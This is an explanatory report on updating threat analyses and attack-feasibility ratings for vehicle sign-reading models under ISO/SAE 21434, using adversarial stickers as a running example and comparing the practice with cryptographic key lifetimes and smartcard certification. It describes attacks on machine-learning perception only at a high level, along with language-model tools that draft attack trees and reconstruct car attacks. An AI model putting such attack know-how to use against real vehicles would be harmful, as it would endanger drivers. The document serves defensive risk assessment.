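Event triggers can miss small changes that add up. Suppose an attack path scores 28, and three papers over two years each remove 3 points from a different factor. If engineers compare each paper separately with the original rating, they get 25 every time and leave feasibility at very low. Together, the papers reduce the score to 19, which is medium. The team should record every reduction, even one that doesn't change the band, and start the next calculation from the new total.

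A yearly review would catch this kind of error, but slowly. If new attacks appear evenly through the year, the average delay before the next review is six months, and the longest is almost twelve. Reviewing every two years doubles both delays. More frequent reviews quickly add up to a lot of work if each one repeats the whole analysis. According to Vielberth and colleagues, a TARA that complies with the standard can take a few days, while a very detailed one can take several months. A short review of the five scores and the reasons for them would take much less time.

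Repeated tests provide the most direct evidence about the manufacturer's own model. Digital tests can be quick, since the AI agents described earlier took less than an hour on average to attack an image defence. But a successful digital attack doesn't show that a printed sticker works on a road, and road tests take more time and people. The manufacturer also has to update the tests, because an unchanged model will give roughly the same result on the same tests every year while attackers improve.

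A reasonable arrangement combines all three methods. Event triggers cover urgent news, and a short review before the yearly report to the authority covers missed papers and accumulated changes. Engineers repeat the tests whenever the model changes, and otherwise at an interval that depends on how thoroughly outsiders have tested the model's defence.

Few companies may yet continuously monitor outside sources for information that could restart a TARA, as companies do at the top level of the maturity model that Vielberth and colleagues propose. The seven industry experts they interviewed in 2024 supported this aim but considered it visionary. One didn't think outside data could guide feasibility ratings, because public databases mostly use CVSS scores, which don't match the vehicle standard's other rating methods. A paper on adversarial examples often has no CVSS score, so engineers have to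 work out what it means for the five factors.

### When a supplier built the model

If the manufacturer bought the model from a supplier, rating an attack requires evidence from both companies. The supplier has the model's parameters and training pictures, and can measure whether a new sticker fools the model. The manufacturer knows how the car uses the model's output, for instance whether the speed control reacts to a single reading or first compares it with a map.

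VDA's *Automotive Cyber Security* (2021), a recommendation from the German car industry association, contains a template for dividing the work between manufacturer and supplier. The manufacturer is responsible for the TARA. The supplier assesses its component without a particular car in mind, and uses that assessment only to check the manufacturer's security goals and requirements. Both companies select sources to monitor and share the analysis of vulnerabilities. They also have to inform each other of, or agree on, how much information is enough to trigger an event.

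A supplier that informs the manufacturer of its triggers, without seeking agreement, might say that it reports only confirmed vulnerabilities. It could then read a paper that makes a known sticker attack much easier, decide that the paper reveals no new vulnerability, and tell nobody. The template's notes mention weaknesses, vulnerabilities and incidents, but not known attacks that have become easier. The two companies should therefore agree on the triggers and include this case explicitly.

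The supplier should also report the effort it measured, not just a rating. Grimm notes that ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't explain how a supplier should pass on a finding that makes attacks on other components more feasible, or how the supplier and manufacturer can keep their assessments compatible. If they use different scales for elapsed time, for example, they can give the same work very different scores. The manufacturer can calculate its own score if the report lists the days, skills, queries, secret information and equipment.

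The contract should cover at least these notifications:

- The supplier tells the manufacturer when a new attack works on the model, when somebody breaks one of its defences, when design data leaks, and before it delivers a retrained model.
- The manufacturer tells the supplier about suspicious images and incidents from the road, and about any change in how the car uses the model's output.
- Each company gives the other a named contact and a deadline for replying.

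Grimm recommends that the manufacturer's security operations centre, the team that monitors its vehicles, coordinate this exchange. Suppliers would then not need to use a general customer hotline. If a supplier sells the same model to several manufacturers, it should warn all of them, because an attack that one manufacturer discovers may work on the others' cars.

### What automated tools have achieved

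Reassessing every component by hand is slow, which makes automation attractive. Yang and colleagues built DefenseWeaver, which uses language models to draw attack trees (diagrams of the steps that lead to a threat) and score each step on the five effort factors. It took an average of 0.43 minutes per case, compared with 36.12 minutes for human experts. Seven security professionals rated the results from 1 to 4. DefenseWeaver's trees scored 2.73 for novelty, compared with 1.33 for the experts' trees, and 3.88 for detail, compared with 2.74. The raters found them about as logical as the experts' trees.

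Penetration tests confirmed 11 of the attack paths that DefenseWeaver found in four vehicle projects. The projects covered two door controllers, a cockpit computer and a keyless entry system, but no camera or lidar model. The tests confirmed that the attacks worked, but not that the effort scores were right.

DefenseWeaver can also adapt to new information, up to a point. To score a step, it looks up similar attacks and their earlier scores in a library of about 5,000 entries from expert assessments. Corrections by analysts go into the library immediately and can influence later assessments. Until an analyst corrects an outdated score, the tool may base new ratings on it. Yang and colleagues measured how well the tool creates assessments but did not test how well it revises them after an attack improves. Grimm found no research on using automation to update TARAs while vehicles are in operation.

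Pi and colleagues tested whether language models could reconstruct attacks missing from their database. They ran 320 experiments with eight models and four documented attacks on a Jeep Cherokee, a Mercedes-Benz, a Nissan Leaf and a BMW i3. In each experiment, they removed the reports on the target attack and hid the car's make and model. The language models could produce the general course of an attack, but the details of carrying it out still required a human expert. Those details largely determine how much time, skill and equipment an attacker needs. Models newer than those tested, which included GPT-5.2, may do better.

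FRAME, Shapira and colleagues' method, is specifically for attacks on machine learning. For each attack, it estimates the likelihood of a digital version and a physical version by multiplying a feasibility score by a success rate. It then combines the two likelihoods and multiplies the result by the impact to get a risk score from 0 to 10. The success rate comes from a dataset of published attacks, and the feasibility score comes from a questionnaire about the system and a fixed list of the conditions each attack requires.

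A company can update the success rates by periodically running the program that searches for new papers and extracts their results. But if a new attack works just as often as an older one and takes a week instead of six months, the success rate stays the same. The feasibility score changes only if somebody revises the questionnaire answers or the list of conditions.

Even a large improvement in success rate may have little effect, because FRAME averages the results of matching attacks. If nine earlier attacks succeeded 40% of the time on average and a new one succeeds 95% of the time, the average rises only to 45.5%, even though a real attacker would choose the new one. The dataset also covers only selected conferences and journals, so it can miss preprints and workshop papers. In a check of 50 records, the automatic extraction had an average accuracy score of 0.8.

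Shapira and colleagues tested FRAME on six systems, including an email security system and a model that ranks customer reviews, but none in a vehicle. Three specialists rated its overall accuracy at 9 out of 10 on average. They judged how well it ranked the risks at the time, so their ratings don't show how well it tracks risk as attacks improve. They also recommended adding a question about the number of queries an attack needs, because monitoring systems may detect attacks that need many.

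## How is a rating revised, and what follows when it rises?

Engineers revise a rating by changing the scores that new evidence contradicts, adding up all five scores again and looking up the new risk value. ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't explain how to do this for vehicles already on the road, and a new edition is unlikely before 2029. Manufacturers therefore need their own procedure, including a plan for restricting or updating a component whose risk has become too high.

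### What the standard leaves open

The process for managing TARAs that Grimm recommended in 2026 had already appeared in *Gap analysis of ISO/SAE 21434* (Grimm, Lautenbach and colleagues, 2023). The analysis drew on industry projects and discussions with practitioners at seven or more vehicle companies. Besides the missing rule on when to update a TARA, it found no instructions in the standard on how to update one or what information an update requires.

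Under their proposal, engineers use a finding on a known attack path to update that path's rating. Any other finding reveals an overlooked threat, which might be a patterned film over the camera lens, and the engineers then have to describe and rate a new path. Likewise, an incident can change the impact rating of a known damage scenario that it fits. If none fits, the engineers need to add a new scenario.

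Engineers also have to update related assessments when a rating changes. A TARA for a whole vehicle covers only broad threats, while separate TARAs for its components hold the details. If the camera supplier finds that a sticker attack has become easier, somebody has to work out how this affects the speed control and then the car. Grimm and colleagues want one process to track these connections and control who may see which part. They don't explain which of the five effort scores to change, how much evidence a change requires, or when a feasibility rating may go down.

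Later work has not filled the gap. *Automotive Cybersecurity* (Lautenbach, 2025), a doctoral thesis by one of the co-authors, still presents the changes as proposals. In December 2025 the standard's working group had not started on a second edition. Krzeszewski (2025), who helps lead the group, reports in *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434* that it expected to begin in 2026 and to need at least three years. The main plans include guidance on carrying out a TARA in different situations, such as from a supplier's viewpoint, but not on updating one after the vehicle is sold. Krzeszewski listed only the major themes, so the group could still add this.

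Two companion documents don't appear to fill the gap either. ISO/SAE TR 8477, which BSI, the British standards body, lists as published in 2026, gives guidance on verification and validation. DIN's German catalogue entry, *ISO/SAE DPAS 8475* (2026), still listed ISO/SAE PAS 8475 as a draft in July 2026. According to Wooderson's *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (2025), the draft introduces targeted attack feasibility (TAF), the rating a component should have once its security controls are in place. A target would make a re-rating easier to discuss with a supplier. If the manufacturer ordered a camera with a target of low and the sticker attack now rates high, both companies can see that the controls no longer meet the target. But Wooderson expected TAF to appear only in an informative annex, which contains no binding requirements.

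The 2021 standard does link new attacks to a fresh analysis in one situation, when a company plans to reuse a component unchanged. According to the text reproduced on Vicky's Page, a website of study notes, the company must analyse the reuse if relevant information, such as the known attacks, has changed. A manufacturer that wants to put its 2026 sign reader into a 2030 car would therefore have to consider the stickers that researchers had developed in between. For the 2026 cars with the same camera, it can rely only on the general monitoring process.

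### A worked re-rating

The evidence in this example is invented, but the points, bands and risk values come from the standard's examples. Before release, engineers give the sticker attack 17 points for elapsed time because they expect an expert to need up to six months. They add 6 for expertise, 3 for restricted knowledge of the model and 1 for an easy window of opportunity. Equipment scores 0 because the attacker needs only a laptop and a printer. The total is 27, so feasibility is rated very low.

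They convert feasibility into risk using the standard's example matrix. Unger and colleagues reproduce this matrix with the same values, as do Merola, Bernardeschi and Lami (2024) in *A Risk Assessment Framework Based on Fuzzy Logic for Automotive Systems*. The table uses the matrix's values for a severe impact.

| New evidence | Score that changes | Total | Feasibility | Risk value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
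| None (at release) | – | 27 | Very low | 2 |
| Stickers designed on public models also fool this model | Knowledge, from 3 to 0 | 24 | Low | 3 |
| Researchers release a program that designs the stickers | Expertise, from 6 to 3 | 21 | Low | 3 |
| Testers with a faster version make a working sticker in 19 days | Elapsed time, from 17 to 4 | 8 | High | 5 |

The first change moves the score by only three points, but it may matter more than the small rise in risk suggests. Although the definition of a vulnerability doesn't mention effort, in one of the standard's examples a company doesn't treat a weakness as a vulnerability because attack feasibility is very low, and it only has to give its reasons. If the manufacturer had set the sticker attack aside for the same reason, it would lose that justification at 24 points and have to start managing the attack as a vulnerability.

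The second change affects neither feasibility nor risk, but it brings the total within two points of the medium band.

The third change removes 13 points at once, and the medium band is only six points wide. A path rated low with 17 points for elapsed time therefore goes straight to high when the time needed falls to a month, because its total drops from between 20 and 24 to between 7 and 11. A path with 25 or 26 points goes from very low to high in the same way. For such paths, a manufacturer can't wait for a medium rating as an early warning.

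The rating also depends heavily on exactly how long the test took. If the testers had needed five weeks, the total would have stayed at 21 and the risk value at 3. With the Common Criteria scale for elapsed time, the total would have been 11, which falls in the high band. If the result depends on whether a test took 30 or 35 days, engineers should report both totals and be wary of relying on the lower risk value.

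A single program can reduce the time, expertise and equipment an attack needs, and the engineers should then rescore all three together. The order of discoveries affects the intermediate ratings but not the final total. If the faster method had come first, the total would have dropped from 27 to 14, which is rated medium, and either of the other findings would then have raised the rating to high.

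### The easiest path decides

The sticker is only one way to make the car misread a speed limit. Suppose the sticker scores 8, projecting a false number onto the sign scores 15, and injecting images into the camera cable scores 26. Under the standard's example rule, the threat takes the rating of its most feasible attack, so the sticker makes its feasibility high. Companies can instead combine the ratings in any appropriate way.

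Under the rule, a control lowers the risk only if it makes all the easy paths harder, as the software company itemis notes in its glossary entry *attack path*. If retraining the model raised the sticker attack's score to 24 but did nothing against projected images, the threat's feasibility would fall only to medium, and its risk value only from 5 to 4.

Some attack paths have several steps, which Unger and colleagues draw as a graph. They carry forward the score of the easiest option when the attacker has a choice, and add the scores when the attacker needs every step. A security measure adds points to the step it makes harder. If software does the calculations, engineers can change one score and see which threats it affects, instead of searching through a large table.

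Adding the scores for each step can make an attack look harder than it is. Two steps that each need an expert would together get 12 points for expertise, even if one person can do both, while Annex G gives only 8 points for a group of experts from different fields. In one example based on a railway standard, Unger and colleagues cap each factor's total at the highest value allowed, which reduces this error but doesn't remove it.

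### Recording the reasons

Engineers can revise a rating quickly only if they know why their predecessors chose the old one. In *Security Engineering for ISO 21434*, Dantas, Nigam and Ruess (2020) argue that repeating a whole assessment after every update is impractical, and that companies should change only the parts the update affects. They also warn that security arguments often rest on undocumented assumptions.

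A record for the last step of the example might look like this. All the entries are invented.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Date | 14 March 2029 |
| Component | Sign-reading model trained in May 2026, camera software 4.2 |
| Change | Elapsed time from 17 to 4; total from 21 to 8 |
| Evidence | Testers made a sticker in 19 days; the car misread the sign on 8 of 10 drives |
| Assumptions | The attacker has the released program and can reach the sign unnoticed |
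| Uncertainty | Expertise could be 3 or 6, so the total could be 8 or 11 |
| Reason to review | A new model, a map check, or a sticker that takes less than a week |

The record should also keep the old score and the reasons for it. If the test later turns out to be flawed, the engineers can restore the earlier rating without starting again.

Benyahya, Collen and colleagues (2025) point out in *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles* that existing TARA methods don't attach a measure of confidence to experts' judgements. A simple remedy is to give each factor a lowest and a highest plausible score. Before the test in the example, the engineers might have estimated that the attack would take between two weeks and three months, which means 4 or 17 points for elapsed time. They might also have been unsure whether it needed a proficient person or an expert, which means 3 or 6 points for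 expertise. The total would then have been between 8 and 24, and the feasibility anything from high to low.

A range this wide is of little use for setting priorities, but elapsed time accounts for 13 of the 16 points between the two ends, so the engineers should test that first. Once the test has settled the elapsed time score, the range narrows to 8 to 11. Feasibility is then high whichever expertise score is right, so the engineers needn't spend more time on expertise.

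Merola and his co-authors express uncertainty by letting neighbouring feasibility bands overlap. They use CVSS feasibility scores, which run from 0.12 to 3.89. The medium band normally starts at 2.00, but in their version a score of 2.00 belongs 48% to low and 52% to medium. Their method combines these shares with the impact to produce a continuous risk value and a measure of its spread, so gradual changes are visible before a score crosses into the next band. A company that uses attack potential would have to adapt the method to its points, and even then it would not smooth out the 13-point step, which comes from the scale for elapsed time.

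While the estimated effort still spans several bands, the engineers have to choose which end of the range to act on. For a severe impact, it is safer to assume the lower effort until a test shows otherwise. But if they do this for every uncertain path, they will rate many paths high, and the well-documented cases may have to wait. Setting a deadline for the test that will settle the rating helps prevent this.

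### What justifies a lower rating

Engineers can lower a feasibility rating if the manufacturer has made the attack harder or if the evidence behind the higher rating was wrong. They should ask for stronger evidence to lower a rating than to raise it, because a rating that is too low can leave a dangerous weakness in thousands of cars, which is worse than the work wasted when a rating is too high.

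If a published attack is hard to reproduce, as Hamon and Junklewitz found with their sticker, that can also justify a lower feasibility rating, at least until somebody fixes the code.

After a change to the car, the length of the test limits the score it can support. Suppose the supplier retrains the model and specialists attack it for two weeks without success. This shows only that the attack takes more than two weeks, which justifies no more than 4 points for elapsed time. With 6 for expertise, 0 for knowledge, 1 for window of opportunity and 0 for equipment, the total is 11, and feasibility stays high. To justify 17 points for time, the specialists would have to work for more than a month without success. The total would then be 24, and feasibility would be low. To get back to the original 27, the manufacturer would also need evidence that stickers designed on public models no longer fool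 its own model.

The specialists also have to design their attacks for the new model, because a test with stickers designed for the old one would prove little. Neither the supplier's own accuracy figures nor a year without incidents is enough to justify a lower rating.

A lower rating applies only to cars that have the improvement. If 70% of the cars have installed the new model, the other 30% keep the high rating. The manufacturer therefore needs a separate entry in its assessment for each group, because an average of the two ratings would be wrong for both.

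### Responding while the cars are in use

Once a risk value has risen to 5, the manufacturer has to decide how to treat the risk. The standard doesn't give a deadline, but Grimm and colleagues recommend that the company decide how urgently to act based on the updated risk. They take their model from IT security, where teams contain a problem, remove its cause and then restore normal operation, repeating steps if the first attempt fails. In a car, containment may mean temporarily reducing what a function does.

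For the sign reader, the main options are these:

| Response | What it changes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the speed control from acting on signs | A misread sign can no longer make the car speed up | Drivers lose a function, and the law may require it |
| Use the function only on roads with reliable map data | The attacker has fewer places to choose from | The map has to be current |
| Compare each sign with the map | A false reading does less harm | Temporary limits may be missing from the map |
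| Install a retrained model | The attack takes more time and skill | The new model needs security and safety tests |
| Replace the camera or control unit | The car can run a more robust model | Every car has to visit a workshop |

Comparing signs with a map may hardly change the feasibility rating. The attacker can make a sticker as quickly as before, but now has to find a road where the map has no speed limit or an outdated one. If this changes the window of opportunity from easy to moderate, the total goes from 8 to 11, and the feasibility rating is still high.

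The comparison can do much more to reduce the impact. If the car always uses the lower of the two limits, a false 80 has no effect wherever the map correctly gives 30. A sticker that turns 80 into 30 would still slow the car down. If the car slows gently and engineers rate the impact as moderate, the example matrix gives a risk value of 3 at high feasibility. Sudden braking on a motorway could be much more serious, so engineers would have to assess that case separately. The original threat also remains on roads without map data unless the speed control ignores signs there.

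### Retraining and over-the-air updates

A retrained model can remove more of the problem, but the manufacturer has to check that it doesn't create new ones. ISO/SAE 21434 applies to updates as well as to the original component. A separate United Nations regulation, UN R156, covers software updates and requires the manufacturer to have a certificate for its software update management system. According to Benyahya and colleagues, this system is meant to show that updates don't add cyber risks. The manufacturer needs the certificate before it can get a vehicle type approved, and has to renew it every three years.

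The safety team also has to test the new model on ordinary signs, because adversarial training often makes models less accurate on unaltered pictures. Suppose the old model misreads one ordinary sign in 1,000 and the new one misreads three. The update would protect the car against stickers but cause more errors in ordinary driving. The team can't use the risk value to settle this trade-off, because feasibility measures an attacker's effort, not how often attacks happen. The team needs to estimate the harm from the extra errors, and may decide to combine the new model with a map check or to keep looking for a better model.

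All this takes time, so a quick restriction can be valuable even if it takes little technical effort. For example, an attack might affect 100,000 cars, 90% of which can receive updates over the air, and retraining, testing and installing a new model might take 200 days. If the manufacturer does nothing in the meantime, the cars spend a combined 20 million days exposed. If it disables the link between sign reader and speed control in the connected cars after 10 days, the total falls to 2.9 million, of which 2 million come from the 10,000 cars it can't reach remotely.

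These numbers are illustrative, and the calculation optimistically assumes that every unconnected car gets the new model on day 200. The calculation still shows why a manufacturer should know in advance how many cars it can reach and how long each step takes. The standard requires a response plan for each security incident, including a way to measure progress, and suggests using the percentage of affected components fixed. The manufacturer can use the same measure for a re-rating, even if nobody has attacked a car yet.

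For cars without remote updates, the manufacturer has to rely on workshops. It can organise a recall or ask owners to have the work done at the next service. Until the work is done, it can tell them to switch off automatic speed setting. This advice costs little, but it protects only those who receive and follow it.

### Cars that can't run a better model

Some control units will be too slow for a more robust model, and the manufacturer may no longer be able to buy a compatible replacement. A map check may still be possible because comparing two numbers takes almost no computing power, but the car needs a current map. Otherwise, the manufacturer can permanently limit the function.

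A company can also retain the risk, but that would be hard to defend if the impact is severe and the feasibility is high. The standard requires companies to treat vulnerabilities so that no unreasonable risk remains. Under the 2023 proposal, a company could close a case without a complete fix only if the remaining risk was low enough to need no further action.

The older cars need their own entry in the assessment for as long as they are in use. A better camera in the next model year does not protect them, even if both cameras have the same product name. When cybersecurity support ends, the manufacturer has to tell its customers. Under the standard, a public announcement is enough for vehicle owners. If the sign reader still has a high rating then, the announcement should explain how to stop the sign reader from controlling the car's speed.

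## How do cryptography and smartcard certification deal with improving attacks?

Cryptographers choose algorithms and key sizes for a set period and publish the date when people should stop using them. Smartcard certifiers set an expiry date for their judgement, and a laboratory must attack the card again for it to stay certified. ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't set either kind of date for feasibility ratings. The cryptographic and smartcard methods have worked for decades, but they depend on conditions that machine learning only partly meets.

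### Strength measured in work

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the most widely used guide to key sizes, *Recommendation for Key Management*. Like the attack-potential method, it measures security by the attacker's effort, but it counts only computing work. If an algorithm has a strength of X bits, an attacker needs 2^(X−1) attempts on average to find the key. Each extra bit doubles the work, so breaking a 128-bit strength takes 65,536 times as much as breaking a 112-bit strength.

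Strength in bits can be much lower than key length, because attackers can use mathematical shortcuts against some algorithms. RSA, which manufacturers can use to sign software updates, needs a 2,048-bit key for 112 bits of strength and a 3,072-bit key for 128. Elliptic-curve algorithms reach 128 bits with a 256-bit key. A system is only as strong as its weakest part, so a 256-bit key encrypted with a 128-bit key has only 128 bits of strength. Similarly, the easiest attack path decides a threat's rating in a vehicle assessment.

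NIST's figures also depend on the attacks known at publication, and NIST warned that new ones could leave some algorithms "completely insecure". It had already lowered its figure for SHA-1, a function that condenses a file before somebody signs it. SHA-1 turned out to give signatures less than 80 bits of strength, and how much less was still a matter of speculation.

A designer can still add a security margin against faster computers. If the computing power an attacker can afford doubles every two years, it grows about 180-fold over 15 years. That growth removes 7.5 bits of security, so moving from 112 to 128 bits more than covers it. However, the extra 16 bits may give no protection against a new mathematical method.

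### Security lifetimes

NIST uses the term "algorithm security lifetime" for the period during which an algorithm should keep data secure. The 2020 edition of its guide allows 112 bits of security for new protection until the end of 2030 and requires at least 128 bits from 2031. From then on, people may still read old data protected with 112 bits, but at their own risk.

The last safe date to encrypt data with an algorithm is earlier than the end of the algorithm's lifetime, because the data must stay secret for some time after it is encrypted. In NIST's example, the algorithm's lifetime ends on 31 December 2030 and the data must stay secret for four years, so the last safe date is 31 December 2026. For data that must stay secret for 15 years, it is the end of 2015.

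Under the guide, government buyers can either select algorithms that should stay secure for as long as the system is in use, or make sure the algorithms are easy to replace. The guide also warns them not to underestimate how long a system will last, since many decisions that people thought were temporary proved inadequate. Always choosing the longest key can make a system unacceptably slow, so it is not a solution.

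The dates need to be updated over time. A draft of the next edition (Barker and Barker, 2025) removes the time frames and refers readers to a separate NIST document on the status of each algorithm. The dates can then change without any revision to the explanation of strength.

### Retiring algorithms before anyone can break them

The largest planned retirement is that of RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. A large enough quantum computer could break both at any key size in use today, though nobody has built one yet. NIST standardised replacements, called post-quantum algorithms, in 2024 after a public selection that took several years.

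*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report from October, gives the timetable for retiring RSA and elliptic curves. Both are deprecated at every approved key size after 2030 (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026), which means that an organisation may go on using them if it accepts the risk. NIST will disallow them after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026). Symmetric algorithms such as AES, in which both sides share one key, stay approved if they offer at least 128 bits (slides by Regenscheid of NIST, 2026).

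Federal agencies have less time for their most important systems. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) reports that a presidential order of June 2026 requires agencies to use post-quantum methods in these systems for agreeing on keys by the end of 2030 and for signatures by the end of 2031.

A car with a 15-year service life can outlast this timetable, though none of these dates binds a carmaker directly. A car sold in January 2027 might accept updates signed with RSA or elliptic curves and stay in use until the end of 2041. NIST's standards would fully support its signatures for the first four years, allow them at the user's risk for the next five, and disallow them for the last six.

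The timetable is more lenient for 2,048-bit RSA than the 2020 guide, which expected a ban on new signatures from 2031. But it is stricter for longer keys than the November 2024 draft. According to a summary by NAESB, a standards board for the North American energy industry, that draft set the 2030 deprecation only for keys with 112 bits of strength.

### What happened to the replacements

The replacements lost a little of their security margin at the end of November 2026. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic used unreleased versions of its Claude models to find quantum algorithms that slightly weaken the mathematics behind two of the new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the results do not break this type of cryptography. Anthropic was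 still "somewhat less confident" in the two standards over the long run.

Two days later, the US National Security Agency (NSA) nevertheless told operators of national security systems to speed up the move to these algorithms. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the NSA considers the ability to replace an algorithm no less important than its strength. The agency asked operators to list the algorithms they use and to decide what to do first about equipment they can't update. A carmaker with old control units on the road needs to draw up a similar list.

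Specialists disagreed about what the NSA knew. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, inferred from the advisory's wording that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had believed. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less convinced because the agency's earlier guidance had already specified larger curves. Hurst also points out that even a proof of security usually shows only that breaking a scheme is as hard as solving some mathematical problem, and how hard that problem is remains an open question. Cryptographic schedules therefore rest on long experience of failed attacks, much as confidence in the two MIT image models does.

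### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, devised a simple test of whether a migration will finish in time. Let x be the number of years for which something must stay secure, y the years needed to replace the old algorithm, and z the years until an attacker can break it. There is a problem if

x + y > z

Suppose a manufacturer starts at the end of 2026 and needs three years to bring a new signature algorithm into production. It sells the last car with the old algorithm at the end of 2029, and that car stays in use for 15 years, until the end of 2044. Here x is 15 and y is 3, so x + y is 18. If a suitable quantum computer arrives in ten years, z is 10 and the last cars are exposed for eight years. Coker notes that technology companies have warned it could arrive within five years, which would expose the last cars for at least 13 years. If z is 20,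 the last cars would go out of use two years before the computer arrives.

The sum is much smaller if the manufacturer can update cars on the road, because a forged signature can do harm only while a car still accepts the old algorithm. If the manufacturer needs three years to prepare the new algorithm and two more to install it everywhere, the total is five years, well under ten. However, an update cannot protect encrypted data that an attacker has already recorded, because the attacker can decrypt the copy when a quantum computer becomes available.

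A sign reader is like a digital signature in this respect, because a sticker invented in 2040 cannot change what a car did in 2030. Replacing the model in time therefore removes the danger. The difficulty is estimating z. For quantum computers, engineers can at least follow the progress of the machines. For attacks on perception, past cases support almost any estimate, since the two MIT models declined slowly while lidar fingerprinting was defeated quickly.

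### Where UN R155 already looks ahead

Two entries in Annex 5 of UN R155 apply this thinking to vehicles. Entry 26.1 covers short encryption keys with long validity periods, which give an attacker time to break the encryption. A key that is adequate on the day of approval may therefore be broken while the car still relies on it. Entry 26.3 covers algorithms already deprecated or "soon to be deprecated", so a manufacturer has to consider an algorithm's future status before the car goes on sale.

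UNECE left the words "soon to be" out of the matching entry in Part B of the annex, which covers mitigations and mentions only deprecated algorithms. The listed mitigation for both entries is to follow best practice in software and hardware development. The regulation also doesn't define "soon". If a car is approved in December 2026 with elliptic-curve signatures, which NIST will deprecate four years later, an auditor could reasonably ask whether they count as "soon to be" deprecated, and the text doesn't settle the question.

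Manufacturers can meet these entries because someone else maintains the list of algorithms. Paragraph 7.3.8 requires cryptographic modules to follow consensus standards, and a manufacturer that departs from them must justify its choice. For perception models, the regulation has no corresponding paragraph and no entry on defences that are likely to fail soon.

### How smartcard evaluators score an attack

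A bank card or passport chip has to keep its key secret even when an attacker owns the card and can open it in a laboratory. A longer key does not protect against an attacker who measures the chip's power consumption or fires a laser at it. Certifiers therefore test chips with practical attacks and score those attacks with a version of the attack-potential method, from which ISO/SAE 21434 derives its own.

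The smartcard version has two sets of points. Identification covers the work of devising an attack and showing that it succeeds on this product. Exploitation covers repeating it on another card with the first attacker's instructions. Evaluators add the two, and also take into account how many cards the attacker uses up and whether the attack required special test samples. To reach the highest level of resistance, a card must have no successful attack that scores below 31 points.

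Breier and Hou similarly distinguish first attackers from followers, but they keep the two totals separate. The smartcard sum covers the difficulty of the whole attack, including discovery. If thieves can attack a car with a downloaded program, the exploitation column alone is a closer measure of the difficulty they face.

If laboratories worked alone, their scores would soon diverge. A European working group called JHAS brings together certification bodies, laboratories, chip makers and card issuers to discuss new attacks. It maintains a restricted catalogue of attack methods and a public scoring guide. When the group learns of a better attack, it can add the method to the catalogue and change the guide, which evaluators then apply to the next product. The general evaluation method changes more slowly. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), published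 in May, is the fourth edition of the evaluation standard, and it has separate checks for products built on components that a laboratory has already evaluated.

European certification more broadly ties protection to what attackers can do. *Methodology for Sectoral Cybersecurity Assessments* (Andrukiewicz, Atallah and colleagues, 2021), written for the EU's cybersecurity agency, grades security controls by the "known attack potentials" they withstand and uses intelligence about real attackers to estimate those potentials. Because the potentials are known ones, the grade describes resistance only to today's attackers.

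### When a certificate no longer fits the attacks

A 2024 EU regulation set up EUCC, the European certification scheme for such products. A certificate lasts at most five years unless the national authority approves a longer period. A chip certified in 2027 would therefore normally need two renewals to stay certified through a car's 15-year life.

The scheme also provides for re-assessment when the threats have changed but the product has not. The laboratory that did the original evaluation reuses the earlier results that still apply and concentrates on whatever the new attacks affect, above all the search for vulnerabilities. The certification body can then confirm the certificate, withdraw it, or replace it with one that has a new expiry date or a different scope. It can also suspend the certificate while the manufacturer works on a remedy.

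Cards already in use keep working after their certificate is withdrawn, and the bank or government that issued them has to decide whether to replace them. But withdrawal lets buyers see that the old judgement no longer holds. A vehicle's feasibility rating, however, is kept in the manufacturer's own files, so another carmaker with the same camera may never learn that it has changed.

Differential power analysis is the best-known attack that changed what evaluators test. Paul Kocher, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun made it public in 1998. They recorded a chip's power consumption during many encryptions and used statistics to recover the key, without damaging the card or finding a fault in the algorithm. In 2001 several chip makers published a common set of security requirements for smartcard chips, which listed this kind of leakage as a threat. To be certified against those requirements, a chip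 had to resist the attack.

Experts and accredited laboratories can still miss flaws. In 2024 Thomas Roche of NinjaLab, a French security company, recovered secret keys from a widely used security token by measuring the electromagnetic signals of its Infineon chip. He exploited a flaw in Infineon's cryptographic software that had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels, so a certificate renewed every five years during that time would have been wrong at each renewal.

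### How machine learning compares

The table lists the features that make the two methods work and compares each with the situation for perception models. The verdicts are inferences from the evidence on image models, lidar and vehicle rules.

| Feature | Found in | Machine learning | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost estimates for the best known attacks | Both | Partly | Papers report success rates and sometimes queries, but seldom days, skill or money |
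| A parameter that buys a predictable margin | Cryptography | Lacks | Larger models and more training images help, but no formula gives the gain |
| Years of public attack before use | Cryptography | Partly | Outsiders tested a few defences hard, and many others only after publication |
| A standard replacement | Cryptography | Partly | Better-defended models exist, but an old control unit may be too slow for them |
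| A closed group that scores new attacks together | Smartcards | Mostly lacks | Researchers publish openly, and carmakers share threats but no scoring guide for perception |
| Accredited laboratories that attack each product | Smartcards | Lacks in vehicle approval | Authorities test a sample of a vehicle's security measures |

The most serious difference from cryptography is that machine learning has no parameter that increases the security margin by a predictable amount. An engineer who wants a larger margin for AES can choose a 256-bit key and calculate how much more work a key search will take. After retraining a sign-recognition model on twice as many images, the engineer has to test the result, and the test covers only the attacks that somebody thought of. Adversarial training has a setting for the size of the changes it prepares a model for, but increasing it doesn't add a predictable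 margin against stickers on signs.

The effort an attack takes is easier to estimate. A laboratory could measure how many queries, days and printed stickers an attack on a particular camera takes, much as a smartcard laboratory counts the cards and hours an attack uses. AutoAttack, the common test for image classifiers, doesn't measure that effort.

Cryptography also has a better record partly because NIST's candidates went through years of public attack before they became standards, while many image defences were attacked thoroughly only after publication. The two MIT models went through something closer to the cryptographers' process and held up much better. This suggests that part of the difference comes from how people test defences, which they can change. It doesn't show that a model tested this way would be safe against physical attacks for 15 years.

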